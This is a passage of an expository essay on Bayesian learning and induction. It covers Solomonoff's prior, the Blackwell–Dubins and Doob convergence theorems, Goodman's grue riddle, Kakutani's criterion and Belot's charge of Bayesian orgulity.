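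This supports the view that data lead to the law, since the data soon rule out rivals that forecast differently. But it also means that a learner whose forecasts are accurate from the start learns almost nothing about which law is true. An accurate record supports a law only to the extent that its rivals would have made different forecasts by now.

### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every law a computer could calculate. In Leike's definition, a universal computer receives fair coin tosses as its program, and the prior probability of a string is the chance that the machine's output begins with that string. These probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop printing. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so simple laws get more weight, but every law that fits the data keeps some. A law that takes 20 bits to specify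 has a weight of about 2⁻²⁰, which gives the limit of 13.9 nats.

By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, this prior strongly merges with every computable law. It may be the closest thing the theory has to a general-purpose learner, but no computer can calculate its forecasts exactly. Program length also depends on the choice of machine. Switching machines changes each weight by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be large enough to rule out any useful guarantee for finite data. Although the total error on a computable sequence is finite, there is no computable bound on how quickly the uncertainty about the next digit shrinks.

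Solomonoff's prior excludes some laws, such as that of a coin whose bias is a number no program can compute. The prior gives probability 0 to that exact long-run frequency, so strong merging fails. Short-range forecasts from the prior still become accurate at almost all times, because it includes coins with rational biases arbitrarily close to the true one.

### Which data the guarantee covers

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem holds "with probability 1", which leaves open which sequences it covers. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, give an answer for one-step forecasts when the law and the learner are both computable and both assign positive probability to every finite string. Their answer uses Martin-Löf randomness, which defines precisely what it means for a single infinite sequence to be typical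 of a law.

A Martin-Löf test is a sequence of sets, generated by a program, in which the nth set has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ under the law. A data sequence fails the test if it belongs to all of these sets, and it is Martin-Löf random if it passes every test. For a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.65, any sequence whose share of 1s does not tend to 0.65 fails some test.

Huttegger and colleagues prove that a sequence is Martin-Löf random for a law exactly when every computable learner that starts close enough to the law has a finite total error on that sequence, measured in relative entropy. A learner starts close enough if the expected value of ln Zₙ stays below some fixed number for all n. Any computable mixture that includes the law with weight w qualifies, because its expected value of ln Zₙ never exceeds ln(1/w).

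One half of the proof uses the learner's total error along a sequence as a test of that sequence. The expected total is finite, so a sequence with an infinite total is atypical. The other half takes any test and constructs a learner whose total error is infinite on exactly the sequences that fail it. The equivalence also holds for forecasts over any fixed number of steps. A similar one-step result holds for Schnorr randomness, a less demanding notion that uses only tests whose probabilities are computable.

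This result links short-range prediction closely to the law. If every learner in this class has finite total error on some data, the data must have every statistical regularity of the law that a computable test could check, including its long-run frequencies. But one learner's success is not enough, because it may have finite total error even on a sequence that fails a test devised for another learner.

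### When the possible laws form a continuum

A countable list cannot include a coin of every possible bias. Joseph Doob's consistency theorem of 1949 covers such cases, and Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, gives a full proof. Each law in the family has a label θ, such as the bias of a coin, and the learner has a prior over the labels. The theorem makes two main assumptions:

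- Given θ, the observations are independent and all have the same distribution.
- Different values of θ give different distributions, which makes θ "identifiable".

Then there is a set of labels with prior probability 1 such that, if the true label θ is in it, the posterior probability of any neighbourhood of θ goes to 1 as the data grow, with probability 1 under the true law. This can hold even if the learner gives no single label a positive probability. For example, suppose the learner starts with a uniform prior on a coin's bias, and 65% of the tosses come up 1. The posterior probability that the bias is between 0.64 and 0.66 is about 96% after 10,000 tosses and over 99.99% after 40,000.

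The proof uses the fact that infinitely many tosses would reveal the bias, since the share of 1s tends to it. The learner's probability for "the bias lies between 0.64 and 0.66" is a martingale, so it converges. Its limit is the probability the learner would have after seeing the entire sequence, which must be 0 or 1 because the entire sequence determines whether the bias lies in that range. Most of the technical work in Miller's proof is showing that one can recover the label from the data in a way that probability theory allows.

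Critics object to the phrase "a set with prior probability 1". If the learner is certain from the start that θ = 0, the set containing only 0 has prior probability 1, and the theorem holds trivially even though the learner could never discover any other value. Miller blames this on a badly chosen prior. When finitely many numbers describe each law, a prior density that is positive everywhere guarantees success except on a set of zero volume. He accepts, though, that Doob's theorem cannot settle whether any particular θ belongs to the exceptional set, and that this set can be very large when describing a law takes infinitely many numbers, even if the prior looks sensible.

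A theorem that Schwartz proved in 1965 removes some of this uncertainty. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (Choi and Ramamoorthi, 2008) explains that it applies to a particular true law. The prior must give positive probability to the laws within any given distance of the true one, measured by relative entropy. Then the posterior probability of any set of rivals that the observations can clearly separate from the truth falls exponentially. For a coin, a prior density that is positive everywhere meets the condition at every bias strictly between 0 and 1, so none of these biases is an exception.

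Both theorems rely on repetition, since every toss gives new information about the same θ. Choi and Ramamoorthi give an example in which the analogue of Doob's theorem fails for observations that are independent but follow different distributions. The two processes that differ only in their first toss show how this can happen. The label is identifiable in principle, but only the first toss gives any information about it.

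### What countable additivity contributes

All of these guarantees assume that the learner's beliefs are countably additive. The run of 1s shows why. Let Bₘ be the event "only 1s up to period m, and a 0 at some later time". As m grows, these events shrink, and no sequence belongs to all of them, because a break must come at some definite period. Countable additivity therefore forces the probability of Bₘ to zero. The prior probability of "always 1" is meanwhile a fixed number w > 0. After m 1s, only "always 1" and Bₘ remain, so the posterior of "always 1" is

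w / (w + P(Bₘ)),

which goes to 1. This works whether the sequences in Bₘ follow some other law or no law at all. For the lottery learner, by contrast, P(Bₘ) is 1/2 for every m, and the posterior never moves.

Pomatto and Sandroni asked whether some weaker assumption might give the same result. They distinguish two doubts that a learner observing lawful data must overcome. The learner must become nearly certain that a law exists and, assuming one does, nearly certain which law it is. The posterior probability of the true law is the product of these two probabilities, so it approaches 1 only if both do.

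A learner can have either kind of confidence without the other. The lottery learner is certain that there is a law but never settles on one. Another learner could average the two measures mentioned earlier, which agree on every finite history but disagree on whether there is a law. Its probability that there is a law would stay at 1/2 on any lawful data, though it would still find the right law if it assumed that one exists.

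By the Structure Theorem, a coherent learner expects to identify the law on every lawful sequence if and only if its beliefs are countably additive on the events needed to pose the question. These are the events one can build from finite histories and single lawful sequences.

The calculation for the run of 1s already contains the main idea of one direction. The other direction is more surprising:

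1. Suppose the learner expects to identify the law. Then for every lawful sequence ω, the ratio P(ω)/P(ω^t) goes to 1, so P(ω) is the limit of P(ω^t).
2. Take the countably additive measure Pσ that extends the learner's probabilities for finite histories, as in the proof of the Pragmatic Induction Theorem. It gives ω the same limit, so P and Pσ agree on every lawful sequence.
3. Every other relevant event differs from an event about a finite history by at most finitely many lawful sequences. So P and Pσ agree on all relevant events, and P is countably additive there.

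It follows that for any set of short-range forecasts, exactly one way of assigning probabilities to the relevant events makes the learner expect to find the law. Every other coherent assignment leaves the learner with a lasting doubt about whether there is a law or which one it is, and this doubt never affects a forecast over any finite horizon.

The theorem shows what someone must accept to hold this view, but it gives no reason to accept it. A countably additive learner must treat all sufficiently late breaks in a pattern, taken together, as negligible, and no data could have shown that they are. Pomatto and Sandroni warn against equating the problem of justifying induction with that of justifying countable additivity, since confidence about a bounded future doesn't require the axiom. Their theorem also covers only deterministic laws, and they describe extending it to laws that involve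 chance as very difficult.

### Two forecasters and a sceptic

Another argument for the view requires neither a shared prior nor absolute continuity. Vovk (2023), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, points out that the Blackwell–Dubins theorem can fail to apply to forecasters who agree on nearly everything. Suppose each forecaster assigns a probability of one in a million to an event to which the other assigns zero. Then neither forecaster's beliefs are absolutely continuous with respect to the other's, however closely they agree elsewhere.

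Vovk replaces the condition with a betting game. In every period, two forecasters give probabilities for the whole future. A sceptic starts with one unit of play money against each forecaster, bets at the odds implied by that forecaster's probabilities, and may never go into debt. Vovk proves that the sceptic can bet so that, whatever the data, either the two sets of long-range forecasts converge or the sceptic's capital against at least one forecaster grows without limit, which discredits that forecaster.

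For one-step forecasts there is also a bound that holds at every finite time. If dᵢ is the largest disagreement between the forecasters in period i, and K₁ and K₂ are the sceptic's capitals against them, the sceptic can ensure that

ln K₁ + ln K₂ ≥ d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ².

If two forecasters differ by 0.1 in each of 2,000 periods, the right-hand side is 20. At least one of the capitals must then be e¹⁰ or more, about 22,000 times the original stake.

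If one of the forecasters is using the true law, the sceptic has at most a 1 in 22,000 chance of ever multiplying its money that much against that forecaster. So the bets will almost certainly discredit a rival who disagrees for this long. This strongly supports the idea that forecasters who keep predicting well end up agreeing. But the argument only compares forecasters with each other. If neither has the law, both could in practice survive the sceptic's bets for a long time, provided they agreed closely enough, and Vovk's result for long-range forecasts gives no indication of how long convergence will take.

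### When a finite horizon is enough

The results so far mostly concern limits, but accurate forecasts over a finite horizon can determine the law completely if the learner already knows that it belongs to a sufficiently narrow class. For instance, someone who knows that a sequence repeats with a period of at most 10 needs only the first 20 digits to know all the rest. Finite-state machines of limited size are another such class.

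Markov chains are the standard example of laws that involve chance. In a chain of order m, the probability of the next outcome depends only on the previous m outcomes. If the chain is also stationary, the probabilities of blocks of length m + 1 determine the whole law. The probability of outcome b after a block a of length m is the probability of the longer block ab divided by the probability of a. The chain rule then gives the probability of every longer string.

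Take a chain of order 1 with these probabilities for pairs of digits:

| Pair | Probability |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.06 |
| 01 | 0.06 |
| 00 | 0.34 |

A 1 has probability 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.6, so the chance of a 1 after a 1 is 0.54/0.6 = 0.9. A 0 has probability 0.4, so the chance of a 1 after a 0 is 0.06/0.4 = 0.15. These two numbers determine the probability of any sequence, even though the table covers only two digits at a time. For example, the probability of ten 1s in a row is 0.6 · 0.9⁹, or about 0.23.

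Both digits keep recurring in this chain, so the learner can keep checking its forecasts after a 1 and after a 0. If it knows that the order is 1 and its one-step forecasts become accurate, it must eventually get both probabilities, 0.9 and 0.15, right. In 10,000 digits it can expect about 6,000 1s and 4,000 0s, which is usually enough to estimate each probability to within about 0.01. For this learner, the accuracy that satisfies a pragmatist also leads to the law.

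Blocks of one digit would not have been enough. A coin with a bias of 0.6 gives single digits the same probabilities as this chain, but it gives the pair 11 a probability of only 0.36. The horizon has to match the order, and a learner that underestimates the order can go wrong even if it knows the probabilities of short blocks exactly. Suppose the first two digits come from fair coin tosses, and each later digit is 1 if the previous two differ and 0 if they are the same. Every pair of adjacent digits then has probability 1/4, as with a fair coin. A learner that assumed the order was 1 would conclude that the digits were independent tosses, even though the first two digits determine all the rest.

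Blocks of three digits distinguish this rule from a fair coin, because 111 never occurs under the rule but has probability 1/8 for the coin. But for any m, a similar rule can make the next digit 1 when an odd number of the previous m digits are 1s, and 0 otherwise. If the first m digits come from fair tosses, every block of m digits has the same probability as for a fair coin, even though each later digit is completely determined by the m digits before it. Unless there is a limit on how many previous digits a rule can use, no fixed block length is long enough to rule out every such rule.

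## The view that accurate prediction leaves the law open

If a rule produces digits that look like fair coin flips, a learner can eventually detect it by examining longer blocks, as long as each digit depends on only a limited number of earlier ones. Sceptics about laws have harder cases, in which a learner forecasts well, sometimes perfectly, but never finds the law however long it watches. Each case has a reply, though some replies are much better than others.

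### Goodman's riddle

In Nelson Goodman's 1955 riddle, an emerald is "grue" if someone observes it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every green emerald observed before that date is therefore also grue. The evidence gathered by then fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two laws predict different colors for every emerald first observed later.

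If two laws make the same predictions until a certain date, they assign the same probability to the data collected before it. By Bayes's rule, even a million correct forecasts before that date would not change the odds between the two laws.

Neth asks what prior a learner should start with, and uses the smallest possible case: two emeralds, each green (G) or blue (B). A learner who knows nothing might treat the possible numbers of green emeralds as equally likely. Two, one and none then get 1/3 each, and the sequences GB and BG share the 1/3 for "one of each". After one green emerald, the chance that the second is green too is

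(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3,

so this learner expects more of the same. A second learner applies the same idea to the number of grue emeralds, where the first emerald is grue if green and the second is grue if blue. This learner gives 1/3 each to GB and BG, and 1/6 each to GG and BB. After one green emerald, it gives only a 1/3 chance that the next will be green.

In a longer version, the change from green to blue comes after the thousandth emerald. Until then "green" and "grue" apply to the same stones, so the two learners make identical forecasts, and their records give no reason to prefer either one. If all thousand are green, the first learner gives the next emerald a 1001/1002 chance of being green, and the second gives it a 1001/1002 chance of being blue.

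The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but this is not enough to rule it out, because people who grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" would define "green" as grue before the date and bleen after it. A more promising reply is to require exchangeability, so that the order of the colours makes no difference. With three emeralds and a change after the first, the grue-counting learner breaks this rule, because it gives GBB a probability of 1/4 but BBG only 1/12. However, one can equally require that the order of grue and bleen make no difference, and this excludes the ordinary learner instead. The uniform prior, which Neth calls the "Hume point", meets both requirements, but a learner who starts from it learns nothing from experience.

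Neth also considers the reply that if someone draws emeralds at random, and their colours don't depend on when anyone looks, then GB and BG should be equally likely whatever language the learner speaks. This is the best of the replies, but its assumption about colour is very nearly the negation of the grue law. Exchangeability also prevents a learner from finding even the simple law that colours alternate. Because the learner ignores order, it will still put the chance of another green at about one half after seeing GBGBGBGBGB.

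The riddle, though, casts as much doubt on forecasts as on laws. At emerald 1,001 the two learners disagree about the next observation, and a few more emeralds will show which was right. A sceptic who grants that the near-term forecasts are correct therefore needs rival laws that diverge only after the forecast period, however long that is.

### Rivals that never come due

Pomatto and Sandroni's Separation Theorem provides such rivals. It states that a coherent learner can be sure of discovering whether a law exists and yet never settle on which law it is, or the other way round. They call doubt about which law is true "Goodman's skepticism", mostly as a mnemonic.

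The simplest example is the lottery learner, which gives each particular switching time probability 0. On a run of 1s, its forecasts are always right, but its probability for "always 1" stays at 1/2. Its prior can be defined without advanced mathematics. Given that a switch will come, any finite set of switching times gets probability 0, and any set containing all but finitely many of them gets probability 1.

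Someone might complain that this learner was rigged to stand still. The general proof uses one that does learn. Half of its belief is an ordinary, countably additive prior that gives some weight to every lawful sequence, and the other half is a lottery like the one above. If the ordinary half gives "always 1" a weight of β, then on a run of 1s the posterior of "always 1" tends to

β / (1 + β).

With β = 0.01, the learner initially gives the law a probability of 0.005. Over an endless run of successes, that probability rises only towards 0.0099, while the probability the learner gives to the next thousand digits all being 1s approaches 1.

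Conversely, a learner can keep doubting that there is a law even when the data follow one. Adapting a construction of Elga's, Pomatto and Sandroni show that for any positive number, there is a coherent learner whose probability that the data follow a law never rises above that number on lawful data. Such a learner can make exactly the same forecasts as one that believes there is a law, even if it puts the chance of a law at one in a million. Other learners expect to find out whether some computer program generates the data, but do not expect to find out which program it is.

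Requiring countable additivity would rule out both doubts, but the requirement doesn't follow from coherence alone or from Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice, from which many Bayesians derive their probabilities. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni note that people can satisfy Savage's axioms, start from compatible opinions and still disagree persistently. So a sceptic who rejects countable additivity breaks no rule of coherence and makes no worse forecasts. This is awkward for the believer, who cannot point to any mistake, and for the sceptic, because no observation by any fixed date would count for or against the doubt.

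### A coin of unknown bias

Sceptics can make their case without giving up countable additivity. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.65, and the learner's prior is uniform over all possible biases. Al-Najjar and Shmaya describe this prior through its forecasts, which make every number of heads from 0 to k equally likely in the first k tosses. After s heads in n tosses, the learner follows Laplace's rule and gives another head a probability of (s + 1) / (n + 2). These forecasts tend to 0.65, but the learner always gives probability 0 to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65, as does any learner with a smooth prior.

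If this concerned only the infinitely distant future, it would be easy to ignore. But the learner also differs from the law at long finite horizons. Suppose it has seen 6,500 heads in 10,000 tosses and must forecast the number of heads in the next k. Its uncertainty has two sources. The tosses themselves vary by chance, which adds about k · 0.65 · 0.35 to the variance. The learner is also slightly unsure of the bias, and because a mistake about the bias pushes every toss in the same direction, this part of the variance grows like k². Together they make the learner's spread, measured by the standard deviation, larger than the law's by a factor of

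√((n + k + 2) / (n + 3)),

or roughly √(1 + k/n).

| Tosses ahead | Spread under the true law | Learner's spread | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.508 | 1.509 | 1.0005 |
| 10,000 | 47.7 | 67.4 | 1.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 477 | 4,790 | 10 |

As the record of tosses grows, the width of the learner's forecast over any fixed horizon approaches that of someone who knows the bias, so the learner meets the standard of weak merging. But when the horizon is as long as the record, the learner's forecast remains at least about 41% wider. After a billion tosses, for example, its forecast for the next billion is still about 41% wider.

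The wider forecast is reasonable. An insurer pricing a million policies from 10,000 past cases would be wrong to use the narrow spread, which only someone who already knew the true rate could justify. The learner hasn't found the law, but the width of its forecasts reflects how uncertain it is.

The usual reply is that the posterior does approach the true bias, and that a close estimate is good enough for most purposes, since the exact value would require infinitely many correct decimal places. An error of δ in the bias changes the expected number of heads in k tosses by kδ, while chance alone moves the actual number by about √(0.2275 · k). For δ = 0.001, the effect of the error is smaller than that of chance until k reaches about 227,000. For much smaller k, someone who has the bias right to within 0.001 forecasts about as well as someone who knows the exact value.

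This reply is convincing for coins, but it depends on coins with nearly the same bias leading to nearly the same forecasts.

### Errors that vanish too slowly

A learner's next forecast can become as accurate as anyone likes while its measure stays as far from the true law as two measures can be. A criterion that Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948 explains how. *A Phase Transition in Random Coin Tossing*, by Levin, Pemantle and Peres, gives the version for coins. Suppose the coin is fair, and a forecaster gives toss t a probability 1/2 + eₜ of heads, with each eₜ fixed in advance. If the squared errors e₁² + e₂² + e₃² + … have a finite sum, the forecaster and the law give probability 0 to exactly the same events. If the sum is infinite, the two measures are mutually singular.

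Two forecasters start by giving heads a probability of 3/4, and both approach 1/2. At step t, one has an error of 1/(4√t) and the other has an error of 1/(4t).

| | Errors of 1/(4√t) | Errors of 1/(4t) |
|---|---|---|
| Error at toss 10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |
| Sum of squared errors | infinite | about 0.10 |
| Largest disagreement with the law about the whole future, after 10,000 tosses | 1 | about 0.002 |

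The first forecaster's errors shrink to zero, but its squared errors, 1/(16t) at toss t, add up without limit. An infinite record would therefore show that its probability measure is wrong, and by the strict measure of distance it is as far from the law as possible. The most sensitive test gives toss t a weight of 1/√t and subtracts the total weight of the tails from that of the heads. The expected result under the fair coin differs from the expected result under the forecaster, and after n tosses the gap is about half the square root of ln n, in standard deviations. After a million tosses it is only about 1.9 standard deviations. A gap of five would take around 10⁴³ tosses, more than anyone will ever collect.

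These forecasters are rather artificial, since they ignore the data. Huttegger and colleagues quote a theorem of Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev that extends the criterion to forecasters who do learn. When the learner and the law both give every finite string a positive probability, absolute continuity holds exactly when the squared one-step errors have a finite sum, with probability 1 under the law. (The theorem measures errors by the Hellinger distance, which for forecasts near one half is almost the same as the plain difference.)

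This explains the uniform-prior learner's case. After n tosses, its squared error is typically around 0.2275/n, so the sum of squared errors grows without limit, as it does for errors of 1/(4√t). If the learner had put positive prior probability on a bias of exactly 0.65 and spread the rest evenly, its errors would have shrunk roughly like 1/n, and the sum would have been finite. Both learners come to forecast the next toss accurately, but only the second comes to forecast the whole infinite sequence of future tosses accurately.

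Small errors therefore do not show that a forecaster has the whole law. The errors must also shrink fast enough for the relevant infinite sum to converge, which no finite record can establish. This limit does not matter to a pragmatist, because all of these forecasters become accurate over any fixed number of tosses. QuantEcon works out the same contrast for normally distributed observations, where errors proportional to 1/√t again give weak merging without strong merging.

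### Rivals that no record can separate

When two measures are mutually singular, an infinite record would at least be enough to tell them apart. Some rival laws are too alike to be separated even then, such as laws that differ only in the first toss. Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1997), in *Patterns, Types, and Bayesian Learning*, treat such laws as equivalent, because the labels don't matter when the predictions eventually agree. They are right as far as forecasting goes, but people sometimes want to know a law because of what has already happened, as historians and geologists do in their work. If the first toss settled a bet, the loser has a reason to ask whether the coin was loaded, even though the answer has no bearing on later tosses.

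A less trivial example follows from a theorem of Levin and colleagues. A walker on an endless grid of streets moves one block in a random direction at each step and then tosses a coin. The walker uses a fair coin everywhere except the starting corner, where the coin lands heads 90% of the time. An observer sees the tosses but not the walker. The walker is certain to return to the corner, and so to use the biased coin, infinitely often. Even so, this process and an ordinary fair coin give probability 0 to exactly the same events. If the observer began by giving each hypothesis probability 1/2, those probabilities would settle at values strictly between 0 and 1, even with an infinite record.

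By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, someone who believes in a plain fair coin will eventually forecast the whole future as well as someone who knows about the walker, because the walker returns to the corner so rarely. On a grid, the chance of being at the corner at step n falls roughly like 1/n, and the squares of these chances have a finite sum. If the walker moves along a single street instead, the chance falls like 1/√n, the sum is infinite, and an observer can work out even the exact bias of the second coin from an infinite record. For some processes in between, an observer with an infinite record can detect the bias if it is above a critical value but not if it is below.

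One could again reply that a difference with no effect on forecasts does not matter, but this is harder to accept here, because the observer has missed a walker, a street grid and a second coin, rather than just being unsure about one toss long ago. Someone who could intervene by holding the walker at the corner would soon discover the second coin, but the observer can only watch.

### When finding the "law" does not improve the forecasts

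A learner can also get close to the true law without forecasting any better. In Jackson and colleagues' example of a fair coin, each possible "law" is a single infinite sequence of heads and tails, which can be read as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. After 30 tosses the learner knows that number to within a billionth, yet it forecasts the next toss no better than before. With the coin of unknown bias, by contrast, getting closer to the truth did improve the forecasts.

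So a learner can approach the truth about a parameter without learning to predict, and can learn to predict without finding the parameter. Jackson and colleagues trace this to a choice that usually goes unnoticed, which is how to divide a learner's overall beliefs into candidate laws. A belief about a coin of unknown bias can count as one big law, as a mixture of coins with different biases, or as a mixture of single sequences. The forecasts are the same in every case. They propose two requirements for a sensible division:

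- The candidates must be *learnable*. Someone who only watches the data must eventually forecast as well as someone whom an informant has told which candidate is true.
- The candidates must *follow patterns*. Someone who knows the true candidate should not change their forecasts of the far future on seeing an early stretch of data.

Single sequences fail the first requirement because watching the tosses never lets a learner predict as well as someone who knows the sequence. A single overall law fails the second because a long run of heads would change its forecasts of distant tosses. Dividing the law into "some bias below one half" and "some bias above one half" also fails the second, since a learner could still learn more about the bias within each half. Dividing it into individual biases meets both requirements.

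Their main theorem shows that a suitable division exists for a broad class of processes. In these processes, early events may have lasting effects, but short stretches of data eventually have little influence on the distant future. Any two suitable divisions allow equivalent long-run predictions. The published version, *Bayesian Representation of Stochastic Processes under Learning* (Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1999), describes the components as learnable and "sufficient for prediction".

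The theorem does not cover every process. Jackson and colleagues describe one with infinitely many coins of unknown and unrelated biases, in which new coins keep coming into use. In a lasting share of all periods, the learner knows nothing useful about the coin being tossed. Someone who knew all the biases would forecast better than the learner forever, so no division into candidates can meet both requirements.

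Where the theorem applies, the sceptic's opponents have a principled answer. If "the law" means a component of a suitable division, a learner whose forecasts become accurate has found everything about the law that matters in the long run. Laws that differ only in the first toss count as the same law, and so do the fair coin and the walker on the grid. But the definition gets this result by leaving out whatever we can't learn from observation, and a sceptic who thinks there really is a walker has no reason to accept that definition.

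## Whether the guarantee concerns the world or only the learner's expectations

Believers and sceptics about laws both accept the convergence theorems, and agree that a coherent learner expects its forecasts to become accurate. But the learner calculates that expectation from its own probabilities, which may be badly wrong. As *Deterministic Convergence and Strong Regularity* recounts, Clark Glymour, John Earman and others complained that the theorems describe how Bayesians believe their opinions will behave, not how those opinions will actually behave.

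The complaint that the guarantee concerns only the learner's expectations is fair for Doob's theorem, whose exceptions are negligible only under the learner's own prior. The Pragmatic Induction Theorem and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, however, concern the world. The first guarantees that forecasts become accurate on every sequence with positive prior probability, and the second holds with probability 1 under the true law.

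Both guarantees, though, require a prior that allows for the truth. Pomatto and Sandroni assume for simplicity that the learner gives every lawful sequence a positive probability. They note that without this assumption their results still hold, but only for the lawful sequences that have positive probability. Only countably many sequences can have positive probability, so every prior gives nearly all sequences zero probability.

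### The charge of orgulity

*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) argues that Bayesians cannot admit that they might fail. In its test problem, a learner sees a sequence one digit at a time and must judge whether the whole sequence has some property, such as consisting only of 0s from some point on. Any finite record is compatible with either answer. The learner succeeds if its probability for the property eventually stays on the correct side of 1/2. Belot calls a learner open-minded if, whatever it has seen, some further data would bring that probability to 1/2 or more and other data would bring it below 1/2.

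Someone who chooses the data can always fool an open-minded learner by alternating forever between digits that push the learner's probability above 1/2 and digits that push it back below.

Suppose a learner gives probability 1/2 to a fair coin and 1/2 to "N fair tosses, then only 0s", where N = 0 has probability 1/2, N = 1 has probability 1/4 and so on. If the latest 1 came in period m, the learner doesn't think endless 0s are probable until period 2m + 1, when its probability for them reaches 4/7. Now suppose the only 1s come in periods 10, 22, 46, 94 and so on. Each 1 comes when the learner already thinks endless 0s are probable, so it will keep changing its mind forever.

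The learner's forecasts are poor too. After a million digits, only seventeen of them 1s, it still gives the next digit an even chance of being a 1. The learner is coherent and gives every finite record a positive probability, but it gives this infinite sequence probability 0, so the Pragmatic Induction Theorem doesn't cover the sequence.

Belot proves that every prior fails on infinitely many sequences, and that an open-minded prior fails on "typical" ones. "Typical" can be explained with a game in which two players take turns adding blocks of digits of any length to a sequence. If the second player can make sure that the finished sequence fools the learner, whatever the first player does, then the sequences that don't fool the learner form a meagre set, which topologists treat as negligibly small. The second player can always do this against an open-minded learner, yet the learner assigns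 probability 0 to the set of sequences that would fool it.

Belot objects to Bayesians' certainty that they will succeed, not to their failures, since every other method for this problem has the same kind of failures. A person might choose a prior as the best one available and still think the data could be a sequence on which it fails, but a Bayesian can't do both. Changing the prior doesn't help, because a new prior that repairs a countable set of failures will fail on infinitely many sequences that the old one could handle.

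The weak point in this argument is the appeal to typical sequences. In the same game, the second player could add enough 1s to bring the share of 1s above 99%, and on the next turn enough 0s to bring it below 1%. In a typical sequence, then, the share of 1s swings between these extremes forever. Hardly anyone expects a coin to do that, so a learner may have good reason to think typical sequences unlikely. But Belot is right that the learner has to give them probability 0, which is a stronger claim than calling them unlikely.

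### Replies from finite horizons and looser probabilities

Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, replied in 2015 that the trouble comes from taking infinite sequences too seriously. Nobody observes an infinite sequence, which is an idealisation of a long but finite record. Nobody can tell from a finite record whether the learner is on a sequence where it will succeed or one where it will fail. If the learner gives every finite record a positive probability, each one is the beginning of sequences of both kinds.

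Huttegger makes this precise with a framework that Andrey Kolmogorov proposed in 1948. It starts from events such as "the first three digits are 110" and treats two events as the same if the difference between them has probability 0. The set of failures has probability 0, so the framework treats it as the impossible event, and convergence to the truth then has no exceptions.

This does answer the charge of arrogance for a learner with a finite future. Such a learner need not be certain of anything, since before it starts it gives a small positive probability to the seventeen 1s in a million digits. The framework is less convincing as a reason to trust the learner. Which events count as the same depends on the learner's prior, as Huttegger acknowledges, so with a bad prior the framework ignores the cases where the learner fails. And anyone could see the failure in that example within the first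 hundred digits, so it does not appear only at infinity.

Huttegger also questions open-mindedness, because no learner can be open-minded about every property and closing one's mind is often reasonable. For example, someone who is sure that a coin has a fixed bias, and that the bias is a fraction, will rule out an endless run of a single digit after seeing one 0 and one 1. In *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, Huttegger (2022) later granted that standard probability theory cannot properly express the idea that some hypotheses may always remain beyond the reach of finite investigation, and proposed a nonstandard theory.

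In a reply also from 2015, Brian Weatherson accepts Belot's argument against learners with exact probabilities but denies that it carries over easily to imprecise learners, who hold a set of priors. Each prior gives probability 0 to its own failure but may give positive probability to the failure of another, so the learner as a whole may not be certain that all its opinions will reach the truth.

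How much modesty this adds depends on the set of priors. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, cite a theorem by Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld about sets made up of all the mixtures of finitely many priors. If those priors agree about which events have probability 0, every member of the set assigns probability 1 to the event that all the members will merge. So a learner who is unsure only whether to give "always 1" a probability of 0.2 or 0.6 is as immodest as before. For a set of this kind, modesty requires priors that disagree about which events have probability 0.

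Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, instead gives up countable additivity. Belot's argument then has no force, because even extreme humility becomes permissible. An example of such humility is the learner from the previous sections whose probability that there is any law stays at 1/2 whatever the data. It can work this out before seeing any data, so it is certain that it will never find out whether there is a law.

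This humility doesn't reach the learner's forecasts, and Pomatto and Sandroni conclude that every coherent view of the world "contains a seed of orgulity".

The seed seems fairly harmless, because the learner's confidence is justified on every sequence with positive prior probability. If a coherent learner is arrogant, it is because of what its prior leaves out.

### How special the prior has to be

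In *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, the economists Ronald Miller and Chris Sanchirico try to test whether most reasonable priors leave out nothing important. They treat a prior as a table with one entry for each possible history, which gives the probabilities for the next outcome, and they fill in the entries at random. Under broad conditions on how the entries vary, the resulting prior has zero probability of merging with the true law, even weakly, whatever that law is.

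In one example, a fair coin decides whether each entry is 1/3 or 2/3. Even if the true law also uses only these two numbers, about half the entries will be wrong, and the learner's forecasts will be off by 1/3 infinitely often.

This is less damaging than it looks, because someone who fills in every entry separately has no beliefs that connect one history with the next, and so cannot learn. Nobody's prior is like that. But Miller and Sanchirico were mainly objecting to economists who treat absolute continuity as a mild technical condition that rules out an occasional perverse case. They want theorists to state what they assume about beliefs, and ideally to base it on experiments with people. The objection to their random tables does not weaken their case for this.

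Spreading the prior widely isn't always enough either. When trials are independent and each has finitely many possible outcomes, a learner will find the true chances if the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of them. David Freedman showed in 1963 that this result fails when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Belot reports that, for any two laws, there is a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the first, yet a learner who starts with it will become more and more certain of the second as data from the first come in. Some priors do lead to the true law in this setting, but they are not typical.

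Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, extends the pessimism from Bayesians to every method of prediction. The simplest result concerns a method that predicts the next digit of a sequence and counts as successful if it makes only finitely many mistakes. Any such method succeeds on only countably many sequences. After its last mistake, its predictions determine all the remaining digits, so each sequence on which it succeeds is fixed by a finite beginning, and there are only countably many of those. The method therefore fails on uncountably many sequences.

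A more lenient standard allows infinitely many mistakes as long as the proportion of wrong predictions goes to zero. Every method then succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but those sequences still form a meagre set. Likewise, when the data come from a law that involves chance and the learner forecasts probabilities, the laws that any given learner can learn form a meagre set among all laws.

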